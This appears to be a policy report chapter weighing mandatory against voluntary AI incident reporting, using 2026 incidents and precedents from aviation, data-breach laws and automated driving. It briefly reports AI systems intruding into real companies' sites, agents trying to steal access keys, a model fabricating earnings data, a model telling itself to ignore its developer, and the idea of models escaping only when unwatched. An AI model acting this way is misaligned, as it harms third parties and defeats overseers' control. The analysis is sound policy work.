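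Irregular notified the developers concerned in late July. Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, and only because The Wall Street Journal had asked about them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) puts the delay at nearly two months. Google had contacted the affected companies but had not told the public because it did not consider the episode an example of "model misalignment", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). It called the episode "mistaken identity" and said the model had "acted appropriately".

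That is a defensible description of the model, since Gemini attacked a target it had misidentified as the assigned one and stopped when it detected the error. But a company whose password an AI system has guessed needs to fix the same weakness regardless of why the system guessed it. When disclosure is voluntary, the developer chooses the criteria, and Google based its criteria on its model's behaviour rather than the effect on other people.

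Mandatory reporting would have helped only if the law covered cases like Google's. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the three state laws' definition of a reportable incident, so more laws with the same definition would not have made Google report any sooner.

### What the companies offer

OpenAI attributes the gaps to the lack of a common standard for developers. In early September it wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents. In one, a model searched public code for other people's leaked access keys and made up earnings data when it could not find the real figures. In another, a model left instructions for itself to ignore messages from the developer.

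OpenAI also announced a procedure for disclosing future incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. When the significance of an incident is uncertain, the procedure favours publishing. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership.

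Six business days is about eight calendar days, roughly half the time California allows. But complex cases that involve third parties go on a slower track with no such target, and RubyGems and Hugging Face would both have been on that track. The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. Nobody outside the company can check which cases it leaves out.

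In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sets out the company's position that Congress should pass mandatory safety rules, including incident reporting, for the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. If a model under development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses its protected systems or confidential information, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. This rule would probably cover the Gemini intrusions, because it applies whether or not they are called misalignment. OpenAI also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but is still working out which ones.

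OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, also calls for shared international measurements and reporting protocols. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026), in *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks*, that the aim is one set of international standards for incidents in tests and in the real world. The proposal was timely because American and Chinese officials had just discussed notifying each other of incidents that threaten national security. Common standards would save a developer that sells the same model in fifty countries a lot of duplicate work, and regulators could compare the reports they receive. But international standards can take years to agree on, and until then a company that supports them can keep deciding for itself what to disclose.

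After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concluded that "voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient." The record supports him on completeness and speed. But voluntary disclosure has been useful, because much of the known detail about these failures comes from companies that published more than the law required.

### Failures that tests miss

Another argument for reporting is that testing may miss failures that appear only in use, so someone has to collect information about them after release. A developer can try a model on thousands of tasks beforehand, but its users will try millions, with tools and data that the developer never thought of. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper, adds that the risks of the most capable systems keep changing because their capabilities are often unpredictable.

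One could argue that the money for reporting would be better spent on improving tests, which can prevent harm instead of recording it. But testers have to know what to look for, and reports of real failures are a good source of ideas. Before May, few people would have thought to check whether the invented company in a hacking exercise shared its name with a real one.

Official testing has its own gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed federal framework centred on mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. An incident might then be the first evidence of a fault. These gaps support having incident reporting as a backstop, but they do little to show whether it should be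 compulsory.

### Warnings and response time

Reports can also protect people uninvolved in the original failure. Irregular told Sabin that the security issues behind the Gemini intrusions had also led to similar incidents with other developers' models. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that companies that can see several incidents together can look for a shared root cause.

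A critic might reply that no government was needed to spread the warning in Irregular's case, because the firm warned its customers itself. But a private warning reaches only the people the sender chooses. Another testing firm with the same weakness in its set-up would have had to wait for the news. Competition also discourages disclosure. A company that discloses a failure is embarrassed, while its rivals learn from the failure without the embarrassment, so each has a reason to let another go first. Requiring all of them to report removes that disadvantage.

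Mandatory reporting may also help careful companies by protecting their reputations. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible one.

Fast reporting matters most while an incident is still under way. During the attack on RubyGems, the registry's staff spent hours fighting agents that OpenAI could presumably have switched off. Some of the packages also tried to steal access keys through a flaw that RubyGems did not repair until July. Willison notes that nobody knows whether they succeeded. A prompt message from OpenAI might have led to an earlier repair.

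That message would have gone to RubyGems, though, not to a government. If the victim is the one who can act, a rule like OpenAI's proposed duty to notify victims could deliver much of the benefit without a central office. Such a rule would not work when the developer can't identify the victims or when there is no victim yet. For example, a developer that discovers its model has helped somebody design a pathogen can notify only the authorities. Officials can also warn a whole sector at once, which a developer with a list of known victims cannot do.

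### Evidence for better policy

Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they regulate AI early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma", and the California report on frontier AI had also raised it. SB 53's reports are meant to ease the dilemma. LawAI adds that real incidents can settle political and factual arguments, since people who disagree about whether a model could do something may agree once it has.

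If no breakout has clearly met the law's definition, those reports can't have contributed much so far. Their benefit is then still only expected, though that doesn't undermine the general argument.

Even a well-designed reporting system would produce incident counts that are easy to misread. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum post about the FRONTIER Act, points out that reports of models escaping could fall either because developers have trained models not to try or because they have accidentally trained them to try only when nobody is watching. The post still supports mandatory reporting because it would pressure companies that would otherwise put speed first.

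Incident counts also mean little without a measure of how much people use the technology. McGregor observes that travellers trust aviation because governments know how safe it is per mile. Ten escapes in a thousand test runs would be alarming, but ten in a hundred million might not be. To calculate a failure rate for AI agents, a government would also need figures on their use, which the state incident forms don't collect. Individual reports are more reliable evidence than totals because a single well-described case can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened.

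### Cost and trivial reports

The most common objection is that mandatory reporting is burdensome. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation in Washington, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome for both developers and deployers. Investigating an incident takes more work than filling in the form. OpenAI gives itself twelve business days for a case that needs only a minor investigation, and a start-up with five engineers might have to stop other work to carry out a similar one.

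Existing state laws largely spare small firms the burden of reporting because they apply only above a high computing threshold. Small firms would face that burden if lawmakers extended the duty to report along the supply chain, as Matias and Zhang propose. A small firm may be the only company that sees its agent fail, and also the least able to afford the paperwork.

The cost of reporting is harder to justify when the reports aren't useful. Thierer worries that disclosure rules adopted "with the best of intentions" may produce information that helps nobody. Bloomberg Government mentions an AI agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check the price. A regulator has no use for a report of that mistake. The OECD's count of incidents rose by almost half between April and October 2025, so a definition of "incident" that included every such mistake could soon overwhelm an agency.

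If the same mistake became widespread, continuous monitoring of the kind Gomez and colleagues propose could reveal it without a report on every case. The risk of too many reports is therefore a reason to design the reporting trigger carefully. For the three state laws, the evidence so far points to the opposite risk, that serious incidents never reach officials.

### Secrets and security weaknesses

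Companies have a strong case against publishing incident reports immediately. If OpenAI had published everything about RubyGems in May, it could have shown criminals a way to steal keys that stayed open for two more months. A report may also describe a training method or safeguard that competitors would like to copy.

Opponents of mandatory reporting have a weaker case against confidential reports, like those in California and New York, than against public ones. The remaining risk is that the agency's own files leak. A government archive of unfixed weaknesses in the most capable models would be an obvious target for a hostile intelligence service. The two states' short forms reduce that risk but also give officials less information.

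### Unsettled definitions and understaffed agencies

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that AI incident reporting rules can't be enforced until terms such as "critical safety incident" are defined. It points to a similar problem in cybersecurity, where Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents count. It would also be unfair to punish a company for misreading a rule that the government hasn't been able to explain.

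The usual reply is that regulators can settle a definition through guidance and practice, as the Commission is trying to do. Bastians and Herbosch, who recommend a purposive reading, also want stronger incentives for voluntary reports. But OpenAI's silence about RubyGems suggests that much can go unreported before the definition is settled. Reporting duties tied to observable events are less vulnerable to the objection about definitions.

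Even a clear definition needs people to apply it. The institute observes that CAISI's proposed evaluations would bind developers only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. Incident reporting has the same limit. Unread reports may even do harm if the public assumes that somebody is acting on them. The EU offers one small sign of what staff can achieve. Its AI Office read OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach and judged it insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta.

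This is a good reason to fund the office before widening the duty to report, but it does little to support voluntary reporting, because someone has to read voluntary reports too.

### State and national rules

From January 2027, an American developer could face reporting duties in three states, with different deadlines. Thierer argued in testimony to the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that the United States would never have led the world in digital technology if it had let "50 State Computer Bureaus" license computing. He was speaking about state AI rules in general, not incident reports in particular.

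The three states' reporting rules still differ little, since they use essentially the same definition and a company can meet all three deadlines by meeting the shortest. OpenAI even sees an advantage in state-by-state rules. Lehane argues that if the states converge, they create a national baseline that Congress can later adopt, an approach he calls "reverse federalism".

Supporters of mandatory reporting have their own reason to dislike a patchwork of state rules. CSET warns that separate state schemes will probably produce data too inconsistent to combine. A single federal rule would therefore suit many people on both sides, if they could agree on its content. Supporters risk getting a federal law that replaces the state requirements with something weaker.

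### The free-market case for restraint

Thierer is open to some reporting but favours a focus on "critical incidents involving very specific capabilities", and he worries that reports could expose companies to lawsuits. Someone who holds this view would say that every disclosure rule takes up the time of the same engineers and officials. If they spend their days on minor failures, they have less time for a model that can help to build a weapon. With a short list of dangerous capabilities, companies would know exactly what to watch for, while customers, contracts and the courts would deal with ordinary mistakes.

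The International Center for Law & Economics, another free-market research group, goes further in its comments on AI regulation in general. It recommends "strategic forbearance", or deliberately holding back while the technology is still changing. Its reasoning draws on option value, the economic idea that a decision is worth delaying if it is hard to reverse and waiting will bring better information. The group argues that a rule written today locks in current guesses about where the danger lies, and could burden new companies long after those guesses have proved wrong. It therefore wants agencies to start by explaining how existing laws apply to AI. For any new rule, it wants them to estimate the effect on competition and on companies trying to enter the market, and to set an expiry date. It also wants Congress to override conflicting state laws on how companies design and train models.

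Applied to incident reporting, this would mean that a reporting duty expires unless it is shown to be useful. Supporters of reporting would lose little from an expiry date, because a few years of reports should show whether anybody uses them. The option-value argument also supports reporting, because waiting to regulate is useful only if information arrives in the meantime, and incident reports are one of the less expensive ways to get it. A government that delays both regulation and reporting may know no more in 2028 than it does now.

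### Proposals in between

Most detailed proposals combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. CSET recommends requiring organisations to report certain incidents, letting anyone volunteer others under official guidelines, and giving members of the public, journalists and watchdogs an accessible route of their own. One national authority would set minimum requirements, which individual agencies could adapt to fields such as health or transport. CSET favours this mixture because each channel misses something. Mandatory rules, for example, cover only the incidents they define, and voluntary reporting in healthcare left out incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

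The events of 2026 strengthen the case for a channel for reports from the public. Outside researchers identified the culprit at RubyGems, and CSET's scheme would have given them an obvious place to send their findings.

Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) propose a lighter alternative, a voluntary national AI Incident Reporting Hub, which NIST would probably run. Laboratories could tell the government in confidence about dangerous capabilities or security weaknesses they found, and whistleblowers would have a clear place to report. The hub would need no agreed legal definition and would place no burden on companies with nothing to report. Companies might also tell it about incidents they would never announce in public. Google might have told a confidential hub about Gemini in July. But it might also have decided that an episode of "mistaken identity" didn't belong there, and the hub could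 not have compelled it to report.

The Future Society would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but would let them decide whether to report near misses and operational failures. Jeanmarie outlined this split and Thierer described his narrower focus in December 2025, before this year's breakouts. The table shows how the proposals would have treated those breakouts.

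| Proposal | What companies must report | What stays voluntary | RubyGems and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer | Critical incidents involving specific capabilities | Everything else | Mandatory only if hacking is on the list and the incidents count as critical |
| Future Society | Deaths, infrastructure disruption, weapons threats | Near misses and operational failures | Voluntary |
| CSET | Incidents that regulations specify | Incidents outside those regulations | Depends on the regulations; outsiders could report both |
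| Croxton and colleagues | Nothing | Everything | Voluntary |
| OpenAI | Intrusions, to the victim; other serious incidents, to the federal government | Other misbehaviour by models | Gemini probably mandatory; RubyGems less clear |

Thierer's focus on capabilities could be broader than the Future Society's list of harms. A model that breaks into three companies without doing any damage has still demonstrated a dangerous capability, so a rule about hacking ability could cover it even though a rule about deaths and disruption would not.

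### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence would help resolve some of these disputes, which depend partly on factual questions: how much companies disclose without a legal duty, how many hours a report takes, what share of reports officials use, and whether a legal duty makes companies less willing to share information with one another. The 2026 record already partly answers the first question. Other industries have required reports for decades, and their experience is relevant to all four.

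How many useless reports to accept in order to catch one dangerous incident is a value judgment. Thierer and the International Center for Law & Economics give more weight to the products and companies that a needless rule would prevent, while LawAI gives more weight to the harm that an unreported failure could cause. Two people could accept the same estimates of both losses and still choose differently, particularly if the worst outcome is an irreversible catastrophe.

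People might also disagree about who is entitled to know about an incident. The owner of a website that an AI model has broken into may feel entitled to an explanation, even if it comes too late to prevent any damage, and the public may feel entitled to one from a company that tests such models. Someone who sees reporting purely as a way to prevent harm would want proof that the explanation makes anybody safer. Lehane's complaint that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" is an argument about entitlement, because it would still apply if the laboratories had set those rules well.

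## What incident reporting has achieved in other industries

Supporters of mandatory AI incident reporting often point to aviation, where regulators have collected reports of accidents and near misses for decades. Most of the evidence from older industries shows only that people filed reports. Some of it shows that the reports led to fixes, but fixes may not measurably improve safety. Evidence that reporting reduced harm is rare, and the best of it comes from laws on stolen personal data.

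### Nine industries and seven design choices

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven features:

- **Goal:** to learn from failures or to hold somebody accountable for them.
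- **Participants:** who submits reports and who receives them.
- **Type of incident:** safety, security or rights.
- **Stage:** a hazard, a situation that exposes people to it, a near miss or actual harm.
- **Enforcement:** voluntary or required by law.
- **Anonymity:** open, confidential or fully anonymous.
- **Follow-up:** sharing the information, publishing it, auditing the company or taking regulatory action.

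Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability influences most of the other choices in its design. Few systems pursue both, because a pilot who expects a fine will not volunteer a mistake. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, while agencies without regulatory powers tend to run those meant for learning. A regulator may even prefer not to hear about incidents, since a long list of them could make its supervision look poor. By this logic, AI developers in Europe would report near misses more candidly to a body other than the European Commission, which can fine them.

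Mandatory reporting duties generally cover severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, and leave near misses to voluntary channels. These duties work badly when the threshold is vague. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, asked manufacturers for documents about defects without specifying which ones, they denied that the defects existed or that the problems concerned safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the problem NHTSA had identified.

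Near misses matter because they are more common than accidents, but it is unclear how much more common. Wei and Heim cite two estimates from healthcare. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues (2016), 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. That is between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one. Shojania and colleagues (2001) put near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. These estimates are too far apart for either to serve as a general rule. The first covers only incidents that hospital staff chose to report, and the second is an upper limit.

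A ratio for AI would depend just as heavily on what counts as a near miss. Reducing near misses prevents accidents only when the two have the same causes.

Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, so their review is better evidence on how to design a reporting system than on whether to have one.

### Aviation

American airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. The National Transportation Safety Board, which has no regulatory power, investigates. Aviation workers can also describe mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary scheme that began in 1975. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs it for the FAA and removes identifying details from the reports. The FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone.

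ASRS had received more than two million reports by 2023, or roughly 40,000 a year. According to Wei and Heim, it regularly sends out information about hazards and has uncovered facts that no other source had. This is good evidence of learning, but it does not show how many accidents the scheme prevented. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) credits systematic monitoring with safety improvements in aviation and several other fields. That is plausible, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades, and no comparable group of American airlines went without reporting.

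It is rarely known what share of incidents a reporting system misses, but there is an estimate for aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife. Dolbeer (2015), cited by Wei and Heim, estimated that 91% of such collisions involving commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. Coverage is probably lower for errors that leave no trace, such as a misheard instruction, because a bird strike often leaves a dent.

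The railway regulator set up a confidential scheme modelled on ASRS and also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted recipient and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough. The FAA had involved the aviation industry in designing ASRS from the start, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes together with labour unions.

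### Medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices must report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Rajan, Kramer and Kesselheim (2015), cited by Wei and Heim, estimated that these mandatory reports make up 90% of the FDA's central database, MedWatch. Without this requirement, the FDA would presumably know much less about malfunctions.

The figure doesn't show how many malfunctions went unreported. Manufacturers could account for a high share of reports because they report diligently, or because doctors and patients report hardly anything. In a study of an emergency department by Reznek and colleagues (2015), healthcare staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified some that staff had not, which suggests why it matters that other groups report too. Manufacturers of various products have also used confidential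 settlements and court orders to keep defects from the public, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the official record.

Failures of devices that contain AI are probably even more under-reported. A nurse notices when an infusion pump stops, but when software that reads scans overlooks a tumour, the result looks like any other clear scan. The doctor may not discover the error for months, and may then attribute it to a difficult image. The manufacturer can report only the failures it hears about, so a small number of reports could mean either that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking it.

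### Stolen personal data

Evidence on data breach laws is stronger because researchers can compare states that already had a law with states that did not. These laws require companies to tell people when somebody has stolen or exposed their personal information. California's took effect in 2003, and 44 other American states had followed by the end of 2009.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, analyzed consumer reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They found that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

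In a working version of the paper, Romanosky and colleagues divided the eight years into half-year periods, which gave 800 observations for the 50 states. Their model removed lasting differences between states and nationwide changes, and adjusted for income, unemployment, population and other fraud. They estimated a fall of 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. Measured as a rate per 100,000 people, the fall was about 4% and only marginally significant. The blogger micheladrien (2008), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, quotes an even earlier draft that found "no statistically significant effect". The result therefore depends on the data and the model.

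The paper describes a 6.1% fall in identity theft "caused by data breaches", but that figure comes from a model of all reported identity theft. If breaches cause at most 35% of known cases, according to the published abstract, a 6.1% fall in the total would mean a fall of at least 17% in the cases caused by breaches.

Breach notification laws were supposed to help consumers protect themselves and push companies that feared bad publicity to improve their security. Many consumers did not act on the warnings. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. In a government survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored letters telling them of a breach. A warning would probably have been more useful to a company such as RubyGems, whose staff were already fighting an attack, than to a consumer with little idea what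 to do.

It is also uncertain how much bad publicity hurts companies. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied the retailer Home Depot, which lost 56 million customers' card numbers in 2014. They compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's, its main rival, within three miles with 114 that did not. Angry customers could easily switch only in the first group. They found no evidence that sales at the stores near a Lowe's fell relative to the others over the 20 weeks around the disclosure.

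However, the sales estimate is imprecise. Its standard error was about nine percentage points, so a relative fall of 15% would also be consistent with the data. The figures for customer visits are more precise and make a relative fall of more than about 6% unlikely. The study covers only the first few months at one retailer. Its findings may also not apply to AI companies, because most people need a hardware shop more than they need any particular chatbot.

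Companies may still have improved their security in response to breach notification laws. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found that firms had significantly fewer breaches once the laws applied to them. They were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to repair weaknesses in their IT controls. This is some of the best available evidence that companies fixed problems. The drop in breaches is more persuasive because, as Romanosky and colleagues point out, a disclosure law tends to raise the recorded number by revealing hidden breaches.

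The effect of a disclosure law seems to depend on its details. Kesari (2024) used data going back to 2000 and a method called synthetic control, which compares each state that adopts a law with a weighted mix of states that have not yet adopted one. The laws differ in whether companies must also tell regulators and in who can enforce them, according to the study's abstract, as reproduced by the consumer group Public Citizen. A basic duty to disclose had only a small effect. But where companies had to report to the state's attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, according to Wei and Heim's account of the study.

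Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not disclose them even when the thieves had also taken the key. Closing that loophole cut complaints about data breaches by 13.1%. Romanosky and colleagues had found no extra benefit from stricter laws, but they defined strictness by how readily a law required disclosure, which organisations it covered and whether victims could sue. They did not test the effect of reporting to a regulator.

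The AI laws in California, New York and the EU require reports to public authorities, so they resemble the more effective kind of data breach law. But an attorney general can also sue a careless company, and fear of a lawsuit may explain more of those breach laws' effect than the reporting does.

### Automated driving

NHTSA's crash-reporting order is the closest existing model for AI because it covers AI products. Since June 2021, it has required named companies to report crashes involving vehicles with automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions (as in a robotaxi), or Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person stays alert. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

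The agency revised the order in 2025. Companies now have five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. The five-day deadline also applies to crashes involving automated systems if a vehicle needs towing. Companies report other crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or crashed alone. They no longer have to file reports for months without a crash.

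The order's definitions leave companies little room for judgement. A company must report a crash once it receives an allegation of one, whether or not it has verified the allegation. "Notice" can come from any source, including a news story. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not wait to report a break-in at a website until it had determined whose agents were responsible.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates how much time companies will spend on reporting. The order names 106 companies, and the agency expects 9,574 submissions a year, including updates. At about two hours each, they should take 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous rules. The average is less than 200 hours per company, though a few large manufacturers will do much of the work. Some commenters disputed the agency's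 estimates.

The number of actual crashes is smaller. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 separate crashes of automated vehicles from July 2021 to June 2025. The automated vehicle was standing still in about 60% of the crashes that happened with the system engaged. In 97% of rear-end collisions, the other vehicle ran into the automated one. Patterns like these are useful to engineers, and a single company could not have found them across the whole industry.

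Recorded crashes of automated cars and other light vehicles rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, then reached 434 in the first half of 2025. The cars may have become more dangerous, or there may have been more of them. The reports don't show which, because companies need not disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains. In May 2026 the agency declined to add mileage to the reporting requirements, saying the order is an early-warning tool and was not designed for comparing companies. The agency can still ask for mileage during an investigation.

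IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by an insurer-funded safety institute. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate crash reports, then about a quarter of the remaining crashes, which did not meet their criteria. That left 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, of which they judged only 22% serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate for its cars, which was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same places. The other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody outside them knows how often their cars crash per mile.

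The order also misses crashes that companies never hear about. Robotaxis send detailed data to their operators, but most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and some send little data back. A manufacturer whose cars send more data may therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars are less safe. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised the revision for not meaningfully addressing under-reporting. NHTSA checks the reports it receives against police reports, press coverage and consumer complaints. It refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

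NHTSA says that reports on Level 2 systems have "informed numerous NHTSA investigations", which can lead to recalls. This is evidence that officials use the reports, but it does not show that the reporting order made cars safer. Waymo's low crash rate does not show this either, since Waymo might have been just as careful without the order.

### Cyber incidents in critical infrastructure

Reporting under the newest of these regimes, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), has not started. Congress passed the law in 2022, after attacks such as the one on the Colonial Pipeline showed how much the government depended on voluntary reports. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

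The duty cannot take effect until CISA issues a detailed rule, and the agency missed its legal deadline for writing one. In July 2026 it expected to finish by September (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026). The rule was still awaiting review there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026), so more than four years after Congress acted, no mandatory reports had been filed under the law. CISA has meanwhile added more technical detail to its existing incident form.

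Part of the difficulty is that there are already at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, spread over 22 agencies, by Wei and Heim's count, and some duplicate one another. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule around them, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Lawmakers who want a federal AI reporting law could avoid some of this delay by writing the definitions and deadlines into the law, as California did, but the rules would then be harder to update.

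### Why proof of reduced harm is rare

| Regime | Reports | Fixes | Less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Over two million confidential reports by 2023 | Regular information about hazards | Plausible, but without a comparison group |
| Medical devices | Mostly from manufacturers, under a legal duty | Not shown by the number of reports | Not shown by the number of reports |
| Data breaches | Recorded breaches rose as states passed laws | More IT expertise among executives, and repaired controls | Identity theft down by about 6% in one study, and complaints by 10% where companies report to the attorney general |
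| Automated driving | 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles in four years | Reports informed investigations | Unknown for reporting itself |
| CIRCIA | None yet | None yet | None yet |

The evidence of reduced harm is stronger for breach laws mainly because they are easier to study. The fifty states adopted them at different times, and consumers reported identity theft to one national agency throughout. Most of the other regimes apply nationally, so researchers have nothing to compare them with. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't mean that reporting fails, but researchers also can't tell how much of aviation's good safety record is due to reporting.

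AI laws will probably be no easier to evaluate. Comparing states whose laws began at different times helped researchers study breach laws, but it would reveal less about AI laws because the same few developers operate in California, New York and Illinois. California's duty began a year before the other two, and a developer that improves its monitoring because of California's law improves it everywhere. A better test would compare information that a government collected before and after a duty began, such as how long developers take to detect incidents, but no government has that baseline yet.

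### How far the comparison carries to AI

ASRS can keep a pilot anonymous among tens of thousands, but the few leading AI developers would be easy to identify, as they would be in the states' annual summaries. Wei and Heim add that the AI industry has virtually no unions to act as partners. A reporting channel for individual employees would offer more anonymity, since employees outnumber companies. A small industry is easier to supervise, though. NHTSA handles 106 companies, and a regulator of frontier developers could know each one's safety staff by name.

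One AI model may answer millions of people a day, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* warns that without usage figures, we can't tell whether a system has more incidents because it is more harmful or because it is more widely used. These figures should be easier to get than the mileage missing from NHTSA's data. Developers that run their own models already count requests, at least for billing, so an incident form could ask for the number of conversations or agent runs. Choosing the right unit would be harder, because an agent that works for ten hours has more chances to do damage than one that answers a single question.

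Pesticide reporting may be a better guide than aviation reporting to who should report AI incidents. Many people handle pesticides, which can also harm people far from the farm, so American reporting draws on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and several government agencies. AI harms are similarly spread across many people and places. Yet the public rarely goes to the government first. In a European Commission survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product and reported it told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a public authority. Someone harmed by a chatbot will probably complain to the company behind the app, which supports Matias and Zhang's case for extending reporting duties along the supply chain.

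AI failures are also harder to reconstruct. Investigators can examine a crashed aircraft and test others of the same design. A language model may respond differently to the same request each time, and an agent's actions depend on the websites and tools it encountered. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that public AI incident databases lack the specialist investigators who produce aviation's records, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that they also lack the diagnostic data that developers can collect.

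NHTSA can check whether a company has left something out of its reports because a road crash usually leaves other evidence, such as a damaged vehicle, a police file and perhaps a witness. When an AI agent misbehaves on its developer's own servers, the only evidence may be the developer's logs, so the case for audits or independent investigators is stronger for AI than for cars.

Finally, an aircraft design can stay in service for decades, so the findings of a slow investigation are still useful, but developers replace AI models within months. By the time an annual summary describes a fault, the model that had it may be gone, and investigators may no longer be able to run it, as METR's researchers found after the Hugging Face breach. Lessons about a particular model's behavior soon go out of date, but lessons about infrastructure, such as the discovery that a shared software service can connect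 agents that should be kept separate, last longer because the next model may run on the same infrastructure. Quick replacement also lets a developer correct a fault in the next version and deliver that version to every user of its service at once, whereas an airline has to ground its planes one by one.

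## Penalties and protections that make companies report

Aviation's confidential scheme protects people who report their mistakes, while data breach laws let an attorney general sue a careless company over what it reports. Governments want AI companies to be candid and careful, but the penalties that encourage care also discourage candour. If officials use reports to punish companies, companies will report less and may look less hard for problems in the first place. Wei and Heim found that individuals and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their main reasons for not reporting.

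### A simple calculation

The conflict is easier to see with numbers. The ones here are an illustration and don't describe any real company. Assume that a developer knows about an incident and cares only about money. It reports when:

*cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of having concealed*

California's maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody else discovers the incident. If the fine is the only cost of concealment, the developer reports only when reporting costs less than $300,000. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about three minutes.

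The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which is $1.5 billion for the same company. The developer would then report if doing so cost less than $450 million. Both figures are maximums, and a company that expects a much smaller fine will base its decision on that fine instead.

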